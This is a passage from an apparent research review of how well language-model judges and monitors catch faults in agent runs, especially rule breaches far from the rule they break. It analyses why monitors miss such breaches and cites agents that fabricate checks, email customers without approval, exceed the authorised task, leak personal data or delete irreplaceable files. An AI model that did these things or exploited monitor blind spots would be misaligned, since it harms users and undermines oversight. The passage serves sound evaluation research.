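Testers insert errors so that they know where each error is and have a correct run to compare it with. But inserted errors may be easier to catch. In 75 of Mohammadi's runs, the agent refunded the full price, but the reply was copied from the correct run and stated the lower authorised amount. This mismatch gave the step-checking judge a second clue. When a real agent handled the requests, it stated the amount it had actually refunded in all 20 refund replies.

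That agent, the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, handled 60 requests. The rule checker and a check of the outcome found faults in 13 of its runs, all of them early stops. The step-checking judge caught six of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 inserted early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded as if the problem had been resolved. The inserted version always said the agent was still looking into the matter, which is much easier to spot. Thirteen runs are a small sample, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

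Inserted errors also tend to be obvious. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) alters agent runs in nine ways, such as cutting a run off halfway or adding a call to a tool that doesn't exist. KC chose alterations that are certain to make a response worse, and acknowledges that this leaves out subtler errors. Natural violations can be very hard for a judge to detect. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), which studies constraints in brainstorming conversations, human annotators marked 27 of 486 constraint items as violated, and the language-model judge marked none.

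The mix of errors also differs between inserted faults and those that occur in use. Mohammadi inserted six types of fault in equal numbers. Wang and colleagues found that 42% of the faults in their failed runs were wrong decisions by agents with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a check that the agent never made. A judge's average score on inserted faults can therefore differ from its score in use, even if its score on each type is the same in both settings.

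Testers can narrow the gap by starting from real errors. *CORRECT* (2025) takes errors that people annotated in real runs and uses GPT-5 to adapt them to successful runs. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in data pipelines, collects some of its faults from public code repositories. It keeps one of these faults only if the symptom appears before the developers' fix and disappears after it, so each natural fault comes with a corrected counterpart. Testers could do the same with agent runs by finding a natural violation and correcting only that step.

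### Why naming the step is harder than flagging the run

If half of the runs are faulty, a guess about whether a 60-step run contains an error is right half the time, but a guess about which step is wrong is right one time in sixty, unless errors tend to occur in the same place. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore compares judges with a rule that always picks the first, middle or last step. When agents left out part of the task, the annotated step was usually near the end, and a GPT-4o judge was less accurate than the rule that always picks the last step. The judge tended to pick an early cause, while the annotation marked the point where the agent gave up. Explaining this convention to the judge raised its accuracy to 85% on one set of runs and 31% on another, but always picking the last step was still more accurate.

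An omission doesn't happen at a particular step, so any step label for it is partly arbitrary. When Mohammadi reran his test, the step-checking judge caught 44 early stops. In six of them it named the last step taken, which was the official answer. In 18 it named the missing next step, which is just as reasonable, and in 20 it named some other step. The label for a long-range violation is also ambiguous, because the violation involves at least two steps. For the lost time-zone fix, one judge might name step 39, where the agent restored the template, and another might name step 18, where the agent made the fix.

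Natural runs can contain several errors that might explain the failure. Wang and colleagues sometimes placed the origin of a failure later than the human label did. In most of those runs, the agents had repaired the labelled error, and a different fault caused the failure. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) also found several plausible failure points in some Who&When runs. It treats that benchmark's labels as generally marking the first mistake, although Zhang and colleagues defined them as marking the decisive error.

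A judge can be good at finding the faulty step in a run even if it can't tell faulty runs from sound ones. In Mohammadi's test, Llama 3.1 flagged nearly every run, but it named the exact step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. Always naming the same step would have been right in about a third of those runs. Tests should therefore report separate scores for flagging runs and naming steps.

A judge can also pick the correct step by luck. Seven commercial models identified the right cause in 48% of the *DataTrace* cases on average, but Kwok and colleagues found that, on average, 18% of a model's correct answers came after it had inspected less than half of the evidence path. A test of long-range violations can guard against lucky guesses by giving credit only when the judge correctly names both the rule and the action that broke it.

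## How often judges catch long-range violations

No published experiment seems to vary only the distance between a rule and its violation, or between a tool result and the action that contradicts it, so we don't know how much distance alone lowers a judge's catch rate. The best available evidence comes from studies of related questions.

The tests with the soundest scoring have short runs. Ghafouri and Mohammadi both compared faulty runs with their clean parents, but no evidence span in their tests could exceed seven steps. The tests with long runs mostly have no clean parents, and they score judges on whether they name an error's category or its step. Judges usually do worse in these tests when the evidence is spread out or the run is long, but each of these differences has at least one possible explanation besides distance, and a few results show the opposite.

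### Early instructions that agents forget

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to scoring long-range and local errors separately. Annotators marked 841 errors in 148 agent logs, and eight language models then had to list the errors in each log, giving each error's category and location. About four fifths of the logs come from GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, and the rest from SWE-bench software issues.

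Context-handling failures occur when an agent loses track of earlier information or instructions. In one example, the system instructions forbid the agent from printing more than 500 characters, and the agent later prints the entire output of a tool that reads a code repository. As with the shop's email rule, the violation looks normal to anyone who hasn't read the instructions. The table compares this category with three others, and its second column is a rough guess at what a reader would usually need.

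| Error category | What usually shows it | Best judge's F1 | Other judges' F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting error | The badly formatted step | 0.57 | 0.23 to 0.44 for five judges |
| Wrong tool | The call and its immediate purpose | 0.53 | 0.26 and 0.27 for two judges, 0.00 to 0.08 for most |
| Goal deviation | The user's request and the later drift | 0.70 | 0.24 to 0.41 for three judges, at most 0.05 for the rest |
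| Context-handling failure | The early instruction and the later breach | 0.18 | 0.00 for nearly all |

The middle rows show that judges catch some long-range violations and miss some local errors, although the first and last rows alone suggest that they miss nearly all long-range violations. Detecting goal deviation also requires a comparison with the opening request, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on it than any judge did on formatting. Most judges missed wrong tool choices, although a reader can often recognise one from a single step.

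A judge that scored 0.00 may still have caught the errors. *TRAIL* has a separate category for failing to follow instructions, and a judge could reasonably put the 500-character breach there, which would earn it no credit under context handling. Scores are also unstable in rare categories. An F1 of 0.18 can come from one correct label and nine wrong or missing ones, so the gap between the best judge and the others may be due to one correct label. Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that many of their categories have very few examples.

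Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest on context handling, at 0.18, but it was one of three judges that could not process the SWE-bench logs because they were too long. Deshpande and colleagues had added output limits in those logs to provoke context-handling failures. Claude's score can therefore come only from the GAIA logs, which record about eight operations on average, compared with 33 in the SWE-bench logs. This makes it a poor measure of how well a judge connects events dozens of steps apart.

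The GAIA logs are still long in tokens, averaging about 287,000. Judges located errors less accurately in longer inputs, with a correlation of −0.38 between input length and accuracy. But the longest inputs tend to be the software logs, which also differ in the kinds of work and errors they contain, so length alone may not explain the drop. All eight judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may do better.

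### Rating one step or the whole run

A judge can miss an error because it fails to connect two steps or because it never looks closely at the step that matters. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for distinguishing these two causes. They took runs by research agents, which search for sources and write reports, and had a language model insert one error into a copy of each. The model changed only the chosen step or passage. Two annotators checked the resulting 472 pairs.

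The judge scores the original and the faulty copy separately, and succeeds if it gives the original the higher score. Among 14 judges reading whole runs or reports, the best success rates were 45.7% for reasoning errors, 54.5% for tool-use errors and 47.5% for errors in the final report.

A judge that gives both versions the same score fails the pair, so these rates can't be compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Frequent ties are probably why Qwen3-32B scored 0% on reasoning errors. The results don't separate ties from cases where the judge preferred the faulty version, so they can't be used to calculate paired discrimination.

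The tool-use results allow a rough comparison by kind of error:

| Judge | Wrong tool (11 pairs) | Wrong search or irrelevant result (67 pairs) | Claim that the sources don't support (54 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.9% | 55.2% | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.8% | 49.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 63.6% | 59.7% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.4% | 28.4% | 42.6% |

A judge can identify a wrong tool choice from the call and a rough idea of the task, but to show that a claim is unsupported, it has to compare the claim with source text that the agent may have retrieved many steps earlier. GPT-5.4 did far better on wrong tools than on unsupported claims, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, even with only 11 pairs. The gap for GPT-5.3-Codex could easily be due to chance, and GPT-5-mini did slightly better on unsupported claims. Checking a claim against a source is also harder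 than noticing an unsuitable tool, even when the source is in the previous step.

The error most like a broken constraint is a search that omits a condition the user set. It has only 11 pairs, and the middle column combines it with two more common errors. It may also be easier to spot than a natural violation, because the original search results remain in place. If the user asks for studies published since 2020 and the inserted error removes the date from the search, the results may still all be from 2020 or later. The judge can notice this mismatch between the search and its results without going back to the request.

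Judges did much better when they rated one step at a time. Success on reasoning errors rose from 37.1% to 55.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 24.1% to 55.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge still sees the request and all earlier steps, along with the step it rates. In the shop example, it would read steps 1 to 51 and then rate the email at step 52, with the email rule still available.

The improvement therefore can't come from bringing the evidence closer together. It probably comes partly from telling the judge which step to examine, since a judge reading the whole run has to find that step itself. The rating scale may explain the rest, because one bad step may not change an entire run's rating on a 1-to-5 scale but can easily change the rating of that step.

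GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each caught different errors when rating a run one piece at a time than when reading it whole. Rating pieces worked better for searches that repeat without progress, conclusions without evidence, and poor wording. Reading the whole run worked better for shallow reflection, where the agent summarises its findings without noticing gaps, and for reports that drift off topic. *Time to REFLECT* concludes from this that errors requiring broad context are easier to see in the whole run. However, its introduction claims that rating pieces helps most with failures that require tracing across stages. Neither claim is based on a measured distance, so the results don't settle which method is better for long-range violations.

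### Finding the first mistake in long runs

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on longer runs. Its benchmark, Traverse, has 1,423 real agent runs with naturally occurring errors, of which 600 are in software engineering, 721 in a computer terminal and 102 in biological data analysis. Some of the material comes from *TRAIL*, so the two studies aren't fully independent. Two annotators located the first mistake in each run, and their agreement on the step had a kappa of 0.73.

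Six frontier models then had to decide whether each run contained a mistake and, if so, name the first one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best on software tasks, naming the right step in 26.8% of the failed runs. GPT-5.5 was best on terminal tasks, at 32.3%. A small verifier that Rahman and colleagues trained for the task did better than these general-purpose judges.

### Why a first mistake is a different target

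These low figures don't mean that judges miss about 70% of long-range violations. Traverse counts a step as wrong only if the agent commits to a decision that changes something, the decision is wrong on the evidence available at the time, and it leads the task away from a solution. The mistyped option at step 23 of the shop run doesn't qualify, because the agent corrects it at once and the migration stays on course. The first wrong step is probably step 39, where the agent restores the template and loses the time-zone fix.

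That mistake is a long-range one, so the two targets can overlap. But a judge that spots the email at step 52 and names it as the first mistake scores zero.

The mismatch is worse if the email is the agent's only error. The email doesn't prevent the migration, so an annotator following the definition might label every step correct. If a judge flagged the run for breaking the user's rule, that would then count as a false alarm, even though the user would want the violation flagged.

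In a separate audit of harmful side effects, Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions. All were unnecessary for the task, and three quarters were irreversible. In one run that counted as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted a directory containing the only copy of a long experiment. The six judges weren't asked about such actions.

The low scores also combine two failures, because a judge that wrongly passes a run names no step and so gets the location wrong too. Claude Opus 4.6 named the right step in 22 of the 306 failed software runs (7.2%), but it flagged only 97 of those runs. It named the right step in 23% of the runs it flagged, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5. Claude's overall score is much lower than GPT-5.5's mainly because it passed more faulty runs.

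### How well the same judges flag faulty runs

Judges score far higher at deciding whether a run contains a mistake, but those scores are weak evidence that they can tell faulty runs from correct ones. The best F1 was 69.9% on software and 88.2% on terminal work. A judge that flagged every run would score about 68% and 86%, because faulty runs make up half of the software set and three quarters of the terminal set.

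The next table compares recall with the false-alarm rate on correct runs, calculated from the published precision, recall and run counts. The final column for each domain gives the difference between the two. Unlike paired discrimination, this difference compares runs on different tasks, because Traverse has no clean parents.

| Judge | Software: recall | Software: false alarms | Software: difference | Terminal: recall | Terminal: false alarms | Terminal: difference |
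|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 0.27 | 98% | 79% | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 0.22 | 97% | 70% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 34% | 0.28 | 93% | 58% | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 0.15 | 92% | 51% | 0.42 |

GPT-5.5 caught nearly every faulty terminal run, but it also flagged about four in five correct ones. Its F1 was much higher on terminal work than on software, but the gap between its recall and its false-alarm rate was smaller. Rahman and colleagues conclude that every judge is biased towards flagging too much or too little, and the table shows that a judge's bias can change with the domain. Claude was the least likely to flag software runs, but it flagged half of the correct terminal runs.

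### Whether longer runs explain the errors

Rahman and colleagues argue that mistakes become harder to locate as runs grow longer. The best judge found the first mistake in 63.2% of failed science runs, which average about 10 steps, compared with 26.8% of software runs, which average about 28. But a random guess is also nearly three times as likely to be right in a 10-step run as in a 28-step run. Terminal runs are the longest, averaging about 33 steps, yet the best score on them was higher than on software runs.

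A fair comparison would hold the domain fixed. The preprint claims that accuracy also falls with length within each domain, but the supporting figure is still an unfilled placeholder, so the claim is unconfirmed.

Judges may also struggle because one mistake is often followed closely by others, and a judge may name a later mistake instead of the first. In software runs, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Consistent with this, GPT-5.5's accuracy on software rises from 21.9% to 48.7% if answers within three steps either way count as correct, although that seven-step window covers a quarter of an average software run.

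A judge can't rely on the agent to point out its mistakes either. In 38.5% of the runs that had a mistake, the agent never acknowledged the first one. In 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs, the last step was correct in itself, so a judge that mainly checks how the run ends would find nothing wrong.

Rahman and colleagues also had language models sort 6,967 mistakes into new faults and consequences of earlier ones. New faults made up 35% of mistakes in carrying out actions and 69% of reasoning mistakes. Two models agreed moderately well on this distinction (kappa 0.64). The labels record which earlier step caused each consequence, so they could be used to measure how many steps separate a fault from its consequences, but they don't record which steps a reader needs to prove a mistake.

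### Results on the longest quarter of runs

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares long runs with the full set more directly. Its 1,000 runs come from four sources, and human annotators labelled every agent message as helpful, neutral or wrong. Once the agent makes a mistake, later steps that depend on it also count as wrong until the agent corrects it. A judge therefore has to remember an earlier error to label some later steps correctly, even if those steps look fine.

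Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning was the best of 20 judges. It labelled 81.6% of steps correctly and got the first error right in 65.8% of runs, counting runs where it correctly reported no error. On the longest quarter of runs from each source, step accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the judge, and first-error accuracy fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points.

The larger drop may be due as much to the mix of runs as to their length. In three of the four sources, failed runs are longer than successful ones. For GAIA, they average 7.8 steps against 4.0. The longest quarter therefore probably contains fewer error-free runs, which a judge can get right by flagging nothing. Accuracy on the first error would then fall even if judges were equally good at finding errors in long and short runs.

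The longest quarter of runs is also long only relative to other runs from the same source. Only 7% of runs from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, have eight steps or more, so most of the longest quarter from that source must be shorter than eight steps. τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, has the longest runs on average, but even its failed runs average only 15.8 steps.

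The τ²-bench results are some evidence against a large effect of distance. First errors there tend to come late and often break a policy that the agent received at the start, while many first errors in GAIA come at step 1. With extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 got the first error right in 65.6% of τ²-bench runs and 49.2% of GAIA runs, and Kimi K2.5 in 65.6% and 58.0%. Gemini did about equally well on both, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on τ²-bench. The comparison is imperfect because half of the τ²-bench runs were successful but only a third of the GAIA runs were, so a judge that flags nothing would score higher on τ²-bench.

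Extended reasoning helped three of the four proprietary judges that Fan and colleagues tested both ways. The figures are for runs of all lengths.

| Judge | First error right, without extended reasoning | First error right, with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.0% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.8% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.2% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.3% | 57.5% |

Fan and colleagues report that on the longest runs, Gemini got substantially worse without extended reasoning but stayed relatively stable with it. They give no separate figures for the two versions, but report that all models lost at least 10.8 points on the first error, so "relatively stable" could still mean a sizeable drop. *TRAIL* also found a benefit from more reasoning, though not specifically on long runs. On the GAIA logs, OpenAI's o3 had a location accuracy of 53.5% at its highest reasoning setting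 and 33.1% at its lowest.

Fan and colleagues read through the judges' mistakes and noticed that judges overlooked policy violations, especially small ones in long texts. Judges also invented constraints and marked correct steps as wrong. A judge that makes both errors could miss a violation of the shop's email rule and also flag the agent for breaking a rule that doesn't exist. Fan and colleagues don't give a rate for either error.

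### Flagging a risky run and locating the risk

*HINTBench* measures both tasks on the same runs, which average 24 steps and contain risky behaviour without any outside attack. On the synthetic runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.3 out of 100 at deciding whether a run was risky. This score averages the F1 for risky runs and the F1 for safe ones, so a judge that flagged every run would get about 43. The best Traverse scores, by contrast, are not well above what flagging every run would achieve on that benchmark.

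The same model scored 36.1 at locating the risky steps and naming the exact type of risk, and no judge reached 37. An answer could be up to three steps off, but it had to identify the right one of twelve types. Claude scored 45.9 when it had only five broad categories to choose from. The low score therefore partly reflects difficulty with the labels, and a judge could find every risky step and still score badly by mislabeling the risks.

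The category closest to a contradicted tool result covers agents that lose track of the current state, for example by repeating an action or relying on a failed call. But other risks in the benchmark are local, meaning that the evidence for them lies in neighbouring messages. In one long run, a hotel address lookup returns an error, and the agent invents an address in its next message.

The way the researchers selected runs may also make the task easier than it would be in practice. They planted one to three risky steps in each synthetic risky run and kept only runs that all three reviewers accepted. This excluded the 29% of candidates that reviewers disagreed about, which are probably the hardest for a judge.

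### The closest figures side by side

The table gives each study's closest comparison between local and long-range errors. The rows cover different tasks, so figures can be compared only within a row, and even those comparisons are subject to the confound.

| Study | Task | Judges | Local or short-run figure | Long-range or long-run figure | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues | List errors by category and location | 8 models from 2024 and 2025 | Formatting errors: F1 of 0.23 to 0.57 for six judges | Context-handling failures: F1 of 0.00 for nearly all, 0.18 for the best | Rare category that overlaps with another |
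| *Time to REFLECT* | Score the original above its faulty copy | 14 models; figures for GPT-5.4 | Wrong tool: 90.9% | Claims that sources don't support: 37.0% | Different kinds of checking, and only 11 wrong-tool pairs |
| Rahman and colleagues | Name the first mistake | 6 frontier models; best score in each domain | Science runs of about 10 steps: 63.2% | Software runs of about 28 steps: 26.8%; terminal runs of about 33 steps: 32.3% | Length changes together with domain |
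| Fan and colleagues | Find the first error or report none | 20 models | All runs: 65.8% for the best judge | Longest quarter: 10.8 to 21.7 points lower, depending on the judge | Long runs are probably error-free less often |
| *HINTBench* | Flag risky runs, then locate and label the risk | Figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No separate local figure; flagging runs: 80.3 | No separate long-range figure; locating and labelling steps: 36.1 | Score depends on the label as well as the step |

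## Why judges miss the link between distant steps

A catch rate doesn't show why a judge missed an error. Suppose a judge reads the shop run and passes it, although the agent emailed every customer at step 52 without approval. The rule from step 1 may have been missing from the judge's input. The judge may also have overlooked the rule, failed to compare it with the email, or noticed the conflict and decided the run was good enough anyway. These failures need different remedies. For example, a longer input won't help a judge that already noticed the conflict.

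### Four failures and how to tell them apart

| Failure | What happens in the email case | Test | Result that points to this failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of view | The judge receives a shortened transcript without the email rule | Search the judge's input for the rule | The rule is missing |
| Not found | The judge receives all 60 steps but overlooks the rule | Ask the judge to list every rule the user set | The list leaves out the email rule |
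| Not connected | The judge knows the rule and reads the email, but doesn't compare them | Show the judge only steps 1 and 52 | The judge flags the email here, but not in the full run |
| Outweighed | The judge notices the missing approval but passes the run because the migration worked | Ask for a list of all violations, then for an overall verdict | The list includes the email, but the verdict is still a pass |

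Testers should follow the table from top to bottom, because a judge can't connect a rule to a later step if it never found the rule. In the two-step test, the tester also has to tell the judge that nobody approved any text between the two steps, and include a pair without a violation, in which the agent sends its draft to the user. If the judge finds no violation in the pair with the forbidden email, distance can't explain the miss.

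A quicker test is to give the judge the whole transcript and ask, "Did the agent email customers before the user approved the text?" If a judge that passed the run now answers yes, it had all the evidence it needed. But the question names the rule, points to the email and asks about nothing else in the run, so the answer can't show whether the judge originally failed to find the rule, connect it to the email or give it enough weight. Asking the judge to list the rules has a similar drawback. A complete list shows that the judge can find the email rule when asked, but not that it found the rule on its first reading.

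Fixing one failure may barely raise the catch rate if others remain. Let $v$ be the probability that the rule is in view, $f$ the probability that the judge then finds it, $c$ the probability that it connects the rule it found to the email, and $w$ the probability that it flags the run after making the connection. Then

$$P(\text{catch}) = v \cdot f \cdot c \cdot w.$$

With invented values of 0.95, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.70, the judge catches the email 45% of the time. A perfect search, with $f = 1$, would raise this only to 57%. A general improvement doesn't identify why judges miss the link. Extended reasoning helped most judges in the test by Fan and colleagues, but it could have helped them search, connect or weigh the evidence.

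### What the judge can see

Judges do much worse when the evidence is hidden, as Ghafouri found when they had to assess medical agents without seeing the tool results. Showing a judge with a narrow view a few more steps seems to help much less. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) studied violations that build up over several harmless-looking steps, such as reading customers' personal details and later emailing them to someone outside the company. They ran Claude Sonnet agents on 40 simulated office and technical tasks and kept 72 of the 357 runs for testing. Claude Haiku judged the test runs one step at a time, either with no earlier context or with the three most recent actions.

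| What the judge saw | Violating runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current step | 52.6% (20 of 38) | 38.2% (13 of 34) | 0.14 |
| A three-step window | 57.9% (22 of 38) | 47.1% (16 of 34) | 0.11 |

The wider window produced two more catches and three more false alarms. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that the extra context made the judge more likely to flag runs without helping it tell safe runs from unsafe ones, but a change of five runs could easily be due to chance. The window may also have been too short to include the evidence, as the runs averaged 8.3 steps. In the shop example, a window covering steps 50 to 52 would not include the email rule.

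The judge may have been right in some of the cases counted as misses. The labels depend mainly on which tools the agent used and how sensitive the files were, so a run could count as a violation even if the agent removed all personal details before sending the email.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also built a monitor that tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. It uses statistics from earlier runs of the same task type to estimate the chance of a violation within a few steps. The monitor caught 94.7% of violating runs and flagged 11.8% of safe ones.

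The task type alone could explain that result, even if remembering earlier steps made no difference. The agents committed violations in 180 of the 200 communication and data-handling runs but in only 6 of the other 157. Flagging every communication and data-handling run without reading it would catch 97% of the violations and flag 12% of the safe runs. The monitor also uses the same kind of tool-based rules that produced the labels, which gives it another advantage over the judge.

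Judges can also miss evidence when long steps are truncated. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find the decisive error in failed runs. They cut each step to 2,048 characters, which shortened 27.1% of the steps. Raising the limit to 8,192 characters reduced that share to 3.5% but did not improve accuracy, which was 24.7%, compared with 26.0% at the lower limit. The missing text may seldom have contained the necessary evidence, or the extra detail may have distracted the models. The basic setup also limited each run to 16,384 tokens. If that limit stayed in place, longer steps would have left less room for the others, so the models would have lost some evidence as they gained more from the longer steps.

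### Knowing what to check

A judge can have the full record and still not look for the relevant rule. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, tested whether monitors detect when an agent drifts from the task its user authorised. For example, a user might ask for one configuration fix, and the agent might also review settings the user never mentioned. Each step uses ordinary tools in a plausible way, so a reader can recognise the drift only by comparing the agent's actions with the request.

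The table shows results averaged over three models and three domains: desktop tasks, financial questions and clinical database queries. The comparison used 81 runs with drift and 80 correct ones.

| Monitor | What it saw | What it checked | F1 on drift | Correct runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | One step | Whether the agent's action was safe | 28.6% | 99.1% |
| R-Judge | Up to three steps | Whether the agent's action was safe | 32.3% | 99.6% |
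| AgentAuditor | The full record | Whether the run was safe | 29.5% | 99.6% |
| The monitor by He and colleagues | The run so far | Whether the agent still followed the authorised task | 86.2% | 99.1% |

Showing the safety judges more of the record made little difference. They passed nearly all the correct runs, so their low scores come from missing drift. They may have correctly answered the question they were asked, since reviewing a few extra settings is unauthorised but not necessarily unsafe. A judge asked only whether the shop run was safe could also pass the email, because a polite message about a server move endangers nobody.

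The monitor by He and colleagues first lists what the user's request requires and what evidence would show that the agent has done it. At each step, a language model then records whether the action fits the agent's role, the user's goal and the available evidence, and fixed formulas turn these records into an alarm. The gap between this monitor and the other systems suggests that knowing what to check matters more than seeing more steps. However, He and colleagues warn that the systems also differ in how they process each step and reach a decision, so the gap can't be attributed only to what they check.

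The researchers also tested whether their monitor used the instruction at all. In each correct run, they replaced only the user's request with one from a different task, which should make the same actions look wrong. The monitor's scores separated the swapped versions from the originals almost perfectly, with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999 in the three domains. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen swapped version scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original, so guessing gives 0.5.

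A tester could do the same with the shop run by replacing the rule at step 1 with permission to email customers at any time. If the judge's verdict on the email stays the same, the rule had no effect on it. But swapping the whole task is a much larger change than swapping one rule, so the high AUC doesn't show that the monitor would detect a single broken constraint.

The runs in this study averaged only 7.9 steps, so they provide limited evidence about the effect of distance between steps. With one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, the monitor's F1 on drift was 95.5% for runs of eleven steps or more and 100% for shorter ones, but the mix of domains also changed with length.

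Knowing what to check doesn't help if the transcript lacks the evidence. He et al. included 87 runs in which the agent only appears to make progress, for example by adding needless checks after finishing the task. With GPT-4o, their monitor caught 30 of 31 such runs in desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows that the work is done. It caught only 2 of 56 in financial and clinical tasks, where the agent mostly reads records and nothing visible changes when it finishes. They attribute the difference to this missing signal, which is plausible, but extra checks are also more normal in finance and medicine, and so harder to call an error.

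### Competing errors

Even a judge that connects the rule to the email may give more weight to something else. Ghafouri and Mohammadi each found judges that mentioned the relevant problem in their explanations but still passed the run, although the evidence was only a few steps apart. The leniency Wang, Hu and colleagues noticed after many harmless turns may be the same kind of failure.

Failed runs contain plenty of other errors that can draw a judge's attention. Qi and colleagues had three annotators examine 50 failed runs with a total of 1,373 steps. The annotators found 381 errors, an average of 7.6 per run, which means that more than a quarter of all steps were wrong. One error in each run was decisive. The other 331 had different fates:

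| What happened to the error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent later repaired it | 205 | 61.9% |
| Later steps continued to rely on it | 104 | 31.4% |
| The agent left it uncorrected, but nothing depended on it | 22 | 6.6% |

In one case, an agent counted four search results as two, which was harmless because it never used the number. A judge has to read the later steps to tell such a slip from one that spoils the rest of the run. In the shop, the agent mistypes an option at step 23 and fixes it at once, but it can't take back the email. A judge that treats the whole run as a series of small slips could dismiss both.

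Qi and colleagues call all 381 errors "local errors" because they assign each one to a step. Detecting many of them may still require distant evidence, because the annotators could mark a step as wrong for breaking an instruction or contradicting an earlier observation. In a separate set of 486 failed runs, Qi and colleagues recorded what the decisive error contradicted. Where the annotators agreed on this, only 1.3% of customer-service errors and 2.5% of coding errors contradicted something in the same step. Nearly all the others conflicted with the task instructions or an earlier part of the run. Qi and colleagues don't give the distance, so the earlier part could be just one step back.

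Annotators agreed moderately on which steps were wrong (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54) and less on what happened to each error afterwards (0.38). The stated procedure kept only labels that all three annotators had chosen, yet all 331 errors have a label, which is hard to reconcile with such low agreement. The share of errors repaired could therefore be well above or below 62%.

Qi and colleagues describe a customer-service run that shows how later errors can hide a broken rule. The airline's policy required every flight in a reservation to have the same cabin class. The customer had 200 dollars to spend, and at step 25 the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight for 152 dollars. The sum was correct and within the budget, so the offer looks helpful to anyone who doesn't remember the policy. When the agent tried to make the change, the system charged business-class fares for both flights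 and the payment failed. The agent then spent many steps trying other ways to pay before transferring the customer to a person. A judge could easily blame the failed payments, which produced visible error messages, and overlook the offer that led to them.

Competition between errors also makes results on long runs harder to interpret. The average number of errors rose with run length, so a judge reading a longer transcript has more wrong steps to choose from as well as more text to search. Either could be the cause when models identify the decisive step less accurately in long runs.

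Qi and colleagues' method gives a rough idea of where misses occur. It flags an error only if it can quote both the wrong statement and the text that the statement contradicts, so it has already linked the two for every error it flags. In 42.1% of the runs where it named the wrong decisive step, it had never flagged the right one. In another 17.7%, it flagged the right step but dismissed the error as repaired or harmless, and in 40.1% it kept the error but chose another step as decisive. In more than half of the misses, the method had already linked the error to the text it contradicted but still chose the wrong step.

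These misses don't seem to depend on the length of the run. The published percentages imply that the method failed to flag the decisive error in about 30% of runs in a set averaging 8.7 steps, 14% in a set averaging 52 steps, and about a third in a set averaging 119.7 steps. But the task was to name the decisive step, so a judge asked to report every violation would have got credit for many of the errors that this method flagged and then rejected.

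### Contradictions placed near and far apart in documents

Researchers can isolate the effect of distance more cleanly in ordinary documents because they can move a statement without changing its meaning. Gokul and colleagues placed two contradicting documents near each other or far apart in a list, then asked Claude 3 and Llama 3 models whether the list contained a contradiction. Most models did about as well or slightly better when the documents were far apart. With a basic prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet was 18.8 percentage points more accurate on distant documents, but the gap shrank to 0.7 points when it was told to think step by step.

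The models had the most trouble with contradictions inside a single document, even though the evidence was close together. They caught between 0.6% and 45.6% of these, depending on the model and prompt, while the best result for contradictions between two documents was 89.3%. Models may be more likely to compare two accounts when a document boundary separates them. If so, judges might also overlook contradictions in an agent's transcript because it reads as one continuous story.

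Distance therefore didn't lower accuracy in this experiment, but Tian and colleagues found that it did when models had to retrieve ten scattered items. The tasks differ in how much the models had to collect. The contradictions may also have been easy to match at any distance, because a language model wrote them and some nearly repeat the original wording. In one pair, the first document states that Apple Remote Desktop is a Macintosh application, and the second states that it is not. The shop's email has no such matching sentence, because it tells customers about a server move and doesn't mention approval.

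Telling a model what kind of contradiction to look for had mixed effects. Gokul and colleagues asked models to pick out the conflicting documents and scored how closely their choices matched the correct set, with 1 being a perfect match. Under a basic prompt, naming the kind of contradiction raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 0.55 to 0.73. It raised Claude 3 Sonnet's score slightly under the same prompt but lowered it when the model had to think step by step. Naming the kind is a much weaker hint than asking about the email rule itself, so these results don't show how well such a question would work.

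Most of the models also caught more contradictions when the altered statement was important to the document. A judge might likewise overlook a rule that the user mentions in passing among many routine instructions.

### Finding both pieces of evidence

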